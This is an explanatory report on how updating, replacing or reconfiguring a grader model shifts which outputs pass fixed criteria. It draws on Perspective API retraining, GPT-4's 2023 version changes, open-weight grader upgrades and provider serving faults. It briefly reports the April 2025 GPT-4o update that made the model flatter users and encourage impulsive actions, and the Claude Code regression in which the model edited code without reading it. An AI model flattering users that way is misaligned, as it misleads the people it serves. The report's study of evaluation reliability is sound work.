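# How Replacing or Updating a Grader Model Changes Which Outputs Pass Fixed Criteria

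## What a grader model does and how its verdicts can change under fixed criteria

A grader, also called a judge model, is a language model or classifier that decides whether a text meets a written criterion, or scores the text against it. When there is more text than people can read, companies and researchers use graders to screen posts and chatbot replies, score AI systems on tests, and supply the reward for training new models. The standard may be a single criterion or a rubric, which is a set of criteria, often with weights.

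Graders are also software, and a provider may replace, reconfigure or withdraw them. Different outputs then pass under the same criteria. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a measurement problem, in which a score can change because the evaluator changed, even though every response under test stayed the same.

### One output, from criterion to consequence

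OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a moderation service that sorts text into categories of harm. One category, "illicit", covers content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". As a requirement, the criterion would run: the output must not give advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. Now suppose that a chatbot on a website for small retailers receives the question why stock keeps disappearing, and replies:

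> Most of the theft happens in the fitting room and at the self-checkout. People wear a garment out under their own clothes, or scan a cheap item and bag an expensive one. It would help to count garments in and out, and to put someone where they can see the tills.

One careful reader passes this output because it advises a shopkeeper on preventing theft, while another fails it because its second sentence describes two working methods that a thief could also use. The criterion allows either verdict because it doesn't specify whether purpose or content counts. OpenAI's only example, the phrase "how to shoplift", somewhat supports the strict reading, since the phrase alone gives no instructions.

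Such splits are common among professional and volunteer moderators. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million logged actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that different moderators had made conflicting decisions in about one case in seven. In nearly half of these disputes one of the moderators was a bot, and the communities were mostly political or controversial, so quieter forums may well see fewer. Disagreement is also concentrated in a narrow band of cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). When two of them later judged only posts on which two models had split, and picked the model with the better decision, kappa was 0.27.

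The grader receives the criterion as part of a longer prompt. According to *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for its grading interface, the operator writes the instructions, with slots that the software fills with the output and, if there is one, a reference answer. The operator also chooses a model, a range of allowed scores and a threshold, which is the lowest score that passes. OpenAI's sample configuration uses a dated version of o4-mini, a range of 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The grader returns a number and its reasoning steps. Under these settings, the retail answer would pass with a score of 0.6 and fail with 0.4.

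That interface scores any reply that is not a number as zero, so a new grader can change the results through its formatting alone. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for verdicts in free text and could not read about 24% of them because the replies hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. This probably happened because Ayyagari had given the model an unusually small reasoning budget. Under the zero rule, each of those replies would have failed an output that the grader had not finished judging.

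The effect of a verdict depends on how it is used. A platform may block the output, queue it for human review or act against the account that sent it. In an evaluation, the verdict counts toward the pass rate. In training, the score itself is the reward, and OpenAI recommends scores that rise smoothly over pass/fail scores. A grader that marks everything slightly lower therefore changes the rewards even if no output crosses the threshold.

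### The enforced policy

The written criteria say what should pass. The enforced policy is the set of outputs that actually pass. If *s*(*x*) is the score that a given grader, with its prompt and settings, assigns to an output *x*, and *t* is the threshold, then

enforced policy = { *x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* }.

In this definition, the written text matters only through its effect on *s*. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) make the same point about moderation in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*: rules in a prompt cannot fully control how a model applies them. The model's role is most obvious in a classifier such as OpenAI's moderation model, where the trained weights set the boundary and the published category descriptions only summarise it. Other graders read the policy on every call. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that developers can steer by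 rewriting the policy. Even so, two models given the same policy will apply it differently.

Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy, 177 rules in about 3,000 words, and asked for a label and the rules that supported it. Two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed, and when they agreed they cited much the same rules. When they disagreed, their citations also differed. On posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. The policy gives some basis for both readings. In a random sample of posts, human labellers agreed that more than half of the posts Gemini 3.5 flagged were unsafe, but under a third of those GPT-5.6 flagged with the same instructions. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports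 a similar spread on a test with several policies, from 32% accuracy for the weakest of six models to 52% for the strongest.

Those comparisons are between different models. Two versions of the same model may differ less on average, but the mechanism is the same, and an operator cannot tell from the criteria how the versions' verdicts will differ.

### How the grader changes while the criterion stays fixed

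In the simplest case, the operator deliberately upgrades the grader by putting a newer model name in the configuration. The operator then knows that the grader has changed and when, but not which verdicts will change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. The models ran on a provider's servers, so this figure includes the effects of both the new weights and any other differences in how the provider ran them.

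The provider can also change the model. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a new model, while a snapshot is a version that the provider says it will not change. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and it says it will keep doing so. A grader that uses this alias sends the same request before and after a move, so its operator learns of the move by reading the changelog or noticing odd results. OpenAI also plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the service's scores may need recalibration. The form of a name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but its claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

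Even a fixed snapshot runs inside a serving stack, which is the hardware, software, settings and filters the provider uses to deliver it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier, without changing their names. It recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations. A customer who graded images on the 24th and again on the 26th had in effect used two different graders, and could have learned this only from the changelog.

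Filters can be even harder to detect. WinBuzzer (2026), a technology news site, reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that altered replies, without notice, to customers suspected of using them to train a rival model. These customers had only the replies themselves to judge by. Researchers objected that such hidden degradation could distort evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible.

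The fourth route is visible replacement, in which the provider sends some requests to another model. Requests suspected of copying now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar fallback to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude app users see a notice, and that a label on the reply names the model that answered. Developers who call the models from their own software get a refusal unless they have asked Anthropic to retry the request on a fallback model. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.

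Graders of harmful content are more likely than most software to trigger filters, because they read the kind of text that sets filters off. If retries are on, one model may grade the ordinary outputs and another the dangerous ones, both under a single configured name. If retries are off, the pipeline has to handle the refusal, and a rule that scores refusals as zero will fail the output.

Withdrawal comes with the clearest warning, because the provider announces a date on which the model will stop answering. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to email affected customers and to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may get two weeks. The version of o4-mini in OpenAI's sample grader had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Terra as the substitute, and a customer who accepts it has upgraded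 on the provider's timetable. After a withdrawal, customers can no longer run the old model to compare it with a replacement. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as graders but had to drop the plan when Google's cloud platform retired the older one during the study.

### Net change and flips

A common first check after any of these changes is the pass rate, but it can hide most of what happened. In an example with invented numbers, an old and a new grader apply the same criterion, at the same threshold, to the same 1,000 outputs.

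| | New grader: pass | New grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader: pass | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Old grader: fail | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The pass rate moved from 70% to 69%, or from 700 to 690 of 1,000 outputs. The two graders gave different verdicts on 150 outputs, of which 80 flipped from pass to fail and 70 from fail to pass. The net change is the difference between those two numbers and the number of flips is their sum, so we can infer little about the number of flips from the net change. With the same pass totals, there could have been anywhere from 10 to 610 flips.

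Whether the net change or the total number of changed verdicts matters more depends on how the grades are used. Someone who reports a single average over a large test may be able to tolerate a net change of ten outputs in a thousand. On a platform that uses the grader to screen posts, 80 people now have their text blocked, and 70 texts that the old grader blocked are now public. If the operator promised consistent treatment, all 150 changes break that promise.

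### Noise in the grader itself

Some of those 150 flips would have occurred without a change of grader, because a grader can return different verdicts on the same output from one call to the next. Part of this variation is deliberate randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates between repeated calls of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The test had only 29 questions, but the studies that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews found a similar pattern, with above 95% identical verdicts at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1. Some graders, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, don't accept a custom temperature.

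Ayyagari measured how often verdicts change when the grader's version is fixed and the temperature is 0. Four graders compared pairs of answers ten times on identical inputs. The flip rate, the average share of pairs of runs with different verdicts, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that rounding differences and the way servers batch requests cause the changes, but did not test this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of about 5%, nearly all of it from close calls. On items where its verdict changed at all, two runs differed about 40% of the time. Its overall winners never changed. These rates may be too low, since the platform could have returned some stored responses.

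Suppose that either grader, run twice on the same 1,000 outputs, flips 50 verdicts. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the number of passes will typically differ by about seven (the square root of 50) between the two runs. The drop of ten passes is then weak evidence of a real change in the pass rate, but the 150 flips are three times what repetition alone would produce.

Suppose the old grader passes an output with probability *p* on each call, the new grader passes it with probability *q*, and the calls are independent. Two calls to the old grader disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two calls to the new one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one call to each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-grader probabilities from the cross-grader probability gives (*p* − *q*)². This excess of flips across versions over flips within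 a version is zero when both graders pass each output equally often, and it grows as their pass probabilities move apart. In the example, the excess is 100 outputs in 1,000. It would be zero if each grader had flipped 150 verdicts on repetition.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the grader of 220 research proposals and selected the top-scoring 30% under each version. Between versions, 27.3% of the selection changed, compared with 18.2% between two runs of GPT-5.5. The version change therefore accounts for about nine percentage points beyond the variation between runs. This difference may come from proposals changing rank or from the grader distinguishing between them less well. A uniform shift in scores can't explain it, because the same proposals would stay on top.

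## Documented cases of hosted models changing without clear notice

Zhang and Yang could compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 because OpenAI still offered both. When a provider changes a model in place, the earlier version is no longer available, so a comparison is possible only if someone saved old texts and their scores. Researchers had done this for the toxicity classifier Perspective API, a widely used grader. The other well-documented cases involve general-purpose chatbots, so the effect of such changes on grading has to be inferred.

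### A grader with a one-sentence criterion

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, opened Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for scoring comments. Its main criterion was a one-sentence definition of a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make the reader leave a discussion. The service returned a score between 0 and 1, and many studies counted anything above 0.5 as toxic, though some used 0.7. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

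Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity was only a loose guide to what its model did. The people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it would drive nobody away. The model scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw did not document. Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time because slurs and coded language change, but it did not number the versions or let customers call earlier ones. It posted some changes to a mailing group, where it warned that it could not announce every update.

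### What happened when researchers scored the same texts again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this retraining in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that another team published in 2020. That team had used Perspective's scores to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Testers give the prompt to a language model and score what it writes next. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original texts with Perspective.

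| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Among the prompts alone, the number counted as toxic fell by about 46%, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023, although the paper's text gives 49% and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. Roughly 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Because about 98% of the flips were in one direction, rather than nearly cancelling out as in the previous section's invented example, anyone who rescored the texts could detect the change from the total count of toxic prompts.

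Pozzobon and colleagues list the ten prompts whose scores fell most and the ten whose scores rose most. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The prompts that rose mostly contained elaborate swear words, and one about "consummate bullshitters" went from 0.10 to 0.78. For these twenty prompts, the newer scores fit the one-sentence definition better than the old ones. The retraining was probably an improvement, but it made scores from different years incomparable. A lower threshold wouldn't have restored the old verdicts, because some scores had risen while others had fallen.

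Perspective's other attributes shifted by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues compared each attribute's old and new scores using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one set of scores into the other. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.189 for threats and 0.046 for flirtation. In a rubric that combined several attributes with fixed weights, the balance between them would therefore have changed too.

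### Rankings and published results

HELM, a Stanford benchmark, used prompts from this collection to compare 37 language models. Each model wrote five continuations per prompt, and HELM reported the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations with Perspective in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's launch. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank on toxicity.

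| Model | Toxic fraction, published | Toxic fraction, rescored | Rank, published | Rank, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places in the ranking with no change in its own score, because the scores of models around it had changed. After rescoring, the models ranked 17 to 34 had toxic fractions between 0.083 and 0.101, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The top of the ranking changed little, and a reader looking for the least toxic models would have picked much the same ones from either list. Models recently added to HELM kept exactly the same scores, which is good evidence that the changes came from retraining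 of the grader and not from random variation between calls.

Many studies also mixed versions within a single result. They used the 2020 scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then scored the models' continuations with the current version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts. For one model from the company Aleph Alpha, the toxic fraction on those prompts was 8.5% with the old sorting and 11.7% with the new. This is probably because the prompts still classed as toxic in 2023 were harsher and drew harsher continuations.

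Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. UDDIA is a method that steers a language model away from toxic wording as it writes. Its developers reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, a measure that takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt. A few months later the same continuations scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Comparing the new score with other methods' old scores would have shown a large gain for UDDIA. Its developers had copied the figures for competing methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA looked worse against its competitors than it had on publication, while DAPT, an older method that trains a model further on selected text, looked better.

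Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that providers number their versions and notify users of updates consistently. Researchers should publish the texts they scored, with the scores and the scoring date. Anyone who compares a new method with an old one should rescore the old one's texts and treat unpublished texts as out of date. A benchmark that keeps adding models should rescore a control set of texts at every addition. If the control scores change, it should rescore all its models, and flag or remove any old result it can't rescore. The conference version extends the warning to every hosted model whose provider neither announces updates nor offers versions.

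### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not help users directly with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026. After the service closes, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score by rescoring the text or produce a new score to compare with it.

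To find out how much research this affects, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and identified 241 that used or studied the service:

| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| System under test, as a baseline | 83 |
| Grader for language models or their outputs | 61 |
| Measure of online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filter for training data | 29 |
| Subject of a critique | 18 |

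Of these papers, 140 used Perspective to measure something or filter data, so its errors and retraining affected their results. One of the researchers labelled every paper by hand. As a check, a language model also labelled the type of use, and its labels matched the researcher's in about 80% of cases. The individual counts could change slightly because some papers fit more than one label.

Hartmann and colleagues are most critical of using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Google and DeepMind have reported removing text that Perspective flagged from their training data. Perspective flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about LGBTQ people too often, so a filter based on it removes much of that writing, and models trained on the rest learn less of it. If Perspective then grades those models, it penalises the same language, so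 a model that learned less of it because of the filter's errors gets a good score. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and Hartmann and colleagues say their account of it rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search.

Together, the two studies imply that a developer who filtered text in 2020 and graded the finished model in 2023 applied two different policies under the same definition, because the service had been retrained. The developer's records would not have shown this, since the service had no version number to record.

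Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets and released about 5.9 million scores. They made the calls between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and stored the time of each one, because a date is the closest thing to a version that Perspective users can record. The archive gives researchers a fixed reference for those texts, but it can't score the output of later models. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves, and they advise new projects to use open-weight classifiers. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service, which is free and accessed through one alias, could put researchers in the same position again.

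Perspective's record looks bad partly because it is unusually complete. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and evidence of their biases, and Hartmann and colleagues caution that closed competitors offer nothing comparable to examine.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known case of a general-purpose model changing dates from 2023, and it shows which kinds of change matter to a grader. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Customers could call either version by date, so the study compared two releases and did not detect a silent swap, but OpenAI had published little about how the versions differed.

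Chen and colleagues asked each version 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 opinion poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and in June it often replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all the poll questions, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. Two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of the answers in March and 7.0% in June, so most of that change came from the update.

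They also asked the models whether numbers were prime, and this result drew the most attention. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that the default guess had changed and that neither version worked out the answer.

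Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to the test. In the last version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy is 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June. The June figure is close to what a model would score by answering "composite" every time. The two teams chose their composites differently, which may explain why the March figure seems to show real ability, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it was right on about 70% of the composites. A model that spotted only those easy composites and answered "prime" to everything else would score about the same, so the revised figures are weak evidence of lost mathematical ability.

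The finding that the same prompt produced different behaviour holds up despite the criticism. The June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. In a later summary (2023), they still saw no evidence of lost capability, but accepted that behaviour had changed for certain prompts and that users needed slightly different ones to get the old results. They also accepted that such changes can break software built on a model and make research hard to reproduce.

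The code-writing test shows the same gap between ability and behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked for code only, sent each reply straight to an automatic judge, and found that the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. When they stripped out everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for March. Its code had improved, but a pipeline that expected the old format would have rejected most of it.

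The most relevant test for graders is probably one of answer format, in which Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no inside square brackets. GPT-4 complied on 99.5% of the queries in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. GPT-4 was not acting as a grader in this test, but many graders return their verdicts in a similar form. Software that accepted only the exact lower-case word would have missed nearly every verdict after the update. If it also counted unreadable replies as failures, nearly every output would have failed.

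The other results suggest subtler effects, though these are also inferences. A grader asked to judge tone or helpfulness might have replied in June that it had no opinion. A grader that read harmful text might have refused more often. A grader told to reason before its verdict would have skipped the reasoning, leaving the operator with fewer clues to why its verdicts had changed.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a net drop of about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some of them correcting earlier errors. If those answers had been a grader's verdicts, an operator watching only the average would have missed about two thirds of the changes.

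### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Providers have also published accounts of their own faulty or unannounced changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

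OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update.

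OpenAI describes only the effect on conversations, so the effect on grading has to be inferred. If an operator had been grading outputs that week with the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the grader would probably have become more lenient wherever the prompt hinted at the verdict the operator wanted or the text under review contained arguments for its own quality. A criterion such as "the reply must not encourage an impulsive decision" would have been at particular risk, because the model itself had become more likely to encourage such decisions. The pass rate would also have changed more than once. Between Thursday and Tuesday the operator could have reached the old model, the new one, and the new one with a revised system prompt, and during the rollout and the rollback two calls made minutes apart might have reached different models. An operator who compared results from before 24 April with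 results from May would not have seen the change, because OpenAI had restored the old model by then.

### Anthropic's serving faults and Claude Code changes

Infrastructure faults can also change a hosted model's output. Between August and early September 2025, three such faults at Anthropic intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its replies. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's computations for the chips. The faults were harder to find because Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's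 statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and that bugs alone caused the problems.

According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had opened an investigation into degraded output quality by early September. On 12 September it announced that it had found the causes, and it added Claude Opus 3 to the models listed as affected by one of them. It published the full explanation on 17 September. Someone who had graded a batch in August could therefore have learned in early September that quality was in doubt, but not what had gone wrong until the middle of the month.

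The effect on a grader is again inferred, and the three faults would have affected it differently. In a batch of 1,000 outputs graded on Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, about 160 calls would have gone to the wrong servers, unmarked and scattered through the batch, though not all of those verdicts would have been wrong. Corrupted tokens would more likely have produced unreadable replies, which count as failed outputs under a zero rule. The compiler bug could have changed the verdict itself while leaving the format intact. Because the faults were intermittent, the operator would have seen extra flips between runs and might well have attributed them to ordinary noise.

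Anthropic reported another case in April 2026, this time in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the trouble began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. It reversed that on 7 April after complaints. A caching change shipped on 26 March contained a bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so users saw what looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

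Users' saved sessions gave better evidence of the change than Anthropic's tests did. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, and found that the model had shifted towards editing code without reading it first. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, though the symptoms match closely. Anthropic's staff had missed the problems, partly because they were running different builds of the tool and the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions. Its evaluations were also too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by a prompt change. Anthropic has since promised to run broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, have more staff use the public build, and roll out changes gradually.

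The changes did not touch the API, so they would not have affected a grader that called Claude directly. They could have affected operators who ran their grader inside Claude Code, for example to review programs against written coding standards. Lower reasoning effort might have meant less checking before a verdict, and the request for brevity might have cut the explanations that people use to audit the verdicts. These effects are also inferred.

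An operator could easily miss a 3% change. Suppose the figure meant three percentage points fewer passes, for a grader as noisy as the one in the previous section's example. On 100 test outputs, the change would remove three passes, while rerunning the same grader would typically move the count by about two. The drop would be clear only on a much larger test set.

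## How verdicts differ between two versions of a grader

In most of the hosted cases, the old model was no longer available to compare with the new one, or the provider had changed other things at the same time. Zhang and Yang avoided both problems by downloading pairs of open-weight graders and keeping the exact files, so any difference between two versions came from the weights or from chance. They describe the differences with a simple formula for how a grader produces a score.

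### Offset, weights and scale

The formula is

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

As before, *s*(*x*) is the score of output *x*. *z*(*x*) is a list of numbers, one for each quality the grader assesses, such as soundness, evidence or novelty. The list *w* holds a weight for each quality, and *w* · *z*(*x*) multiplies each quality by its weight and adds up the results. The offset *b* is the same for every output. The increasing function *g* turns the total into the reported score, so a higher total never gets a lower score. The formula describes patterns in a language model's scores, and nobody can read its quantities off the model itself.

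Suppose a grader assesses only soundness and novelty and passes proposals that score 6 or above. Proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 5 and 7. The old grader weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3, adds no offset and reports the total unchanged.

| Grader | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6.8, pass | 5.6, fail |
| New version with *b* lower by 1 | 5.8, fail | 4.6, fail |
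| New version with the two weights swapped | 5.2, fail | 6.4, pass |
| New version with a nearly flat *g* | 6, pass | 6, pass |

When only *b* falls, both scores drop by the same amount and A still ranks above B, so a threshold of 5 would restore the old verdicts. Zhang and Yang call this an origin change. Swapping the weights produces an order change, in which B overtakes A and no threshold can pass A and fail B. A nearly flat *g* produces a resolution change. In the example, it maps the two totals to 6.08 and 5.96, and a grader that reports whole numbers gives both proposals a 6.

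An operator might hope to convert old scores into new ones. Zhang and Yang prove that this works if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number *c*. The conversion is then

*h*(*s*) = *g*ₙₑw(*c*(*g*ₒₗd⁻¹(*s*) − *b*ₒₗd) + *b*ₙₑw),

which works back from the old score to the weighted total and then applies the new offset and scale. If the weights changed in any other way, and the outputs are varied enough, no increasing conversion exists. Take two outputs with the same old score, one stronger on soundness and the other on novelty. A grader that now gives more weight to novelty scores them differently, but a conversion starts from one old score and can return only one new score. If the first output is made very slightly sounder, the old grader ranks it higher and the new grader ranks it lower.

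The formula probably oversimplifies by assuming that both versions assess the qualities identically and differ only in what they do with the assessments. Zhang and Yang had a third model compare the reasons that the two versions in each pair gave for their scores. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the two versions had made the same assessment but scored it differently in 46% of cases for the Qwen pair, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked the third model's comparisons, but they suggest that new versions often find different flaws in the same text, which a formula with a fixed *z* can't represent.

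### Three open-weight upgrades

The three upgrades were Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral pairs kept the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. Zhang and Yang gave every version the same rubric and settings and committed to their hypotheses and analysis plans in writing before each stage.

The graders scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and confirmed flaws. Zhang and Yang used 48 of the proposals as test items (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and the other 300 as a wider pool. They expressed score shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. For Qwen, a third of an SD is roughly half a point on the scoring scale.

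| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, test items | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Average shift, wider pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, range includes zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed items | 1.88 to 3.17 SD | 1.00 to 3.92 SD | 0.73 to 0.24 SD |
| Change in the top-scoring 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
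| Same, for one version run twice (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |

The Qwen update comes closest to a pure origin change, in which every score shifts by the same amount. The new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals, and by similar amounts on the test items and the wider pool. It also separated clean from flawed proposals better. Individual proposals still shifted by different amounts, and a linear conversion of the old scores would remove less than 8% of that variation. Much of the rest is probably noise, because the difference between the two versions' scores for a proposal on one pass barely predicted the difference on the next.

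Gemma's small average shift is misleading because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancel. When Zhang and Yang split the pool into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores, the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. It also reordered many of the proposals. Gemma 4 looked stricter on the test items than it was on the pool, perhaps because a quarter of the items were included for their flaws.

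The reordering was mostly an improvement. Gemma 4's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. As with Perspective's retraining, old and new scores are not comparable, even though the grader probably improved.

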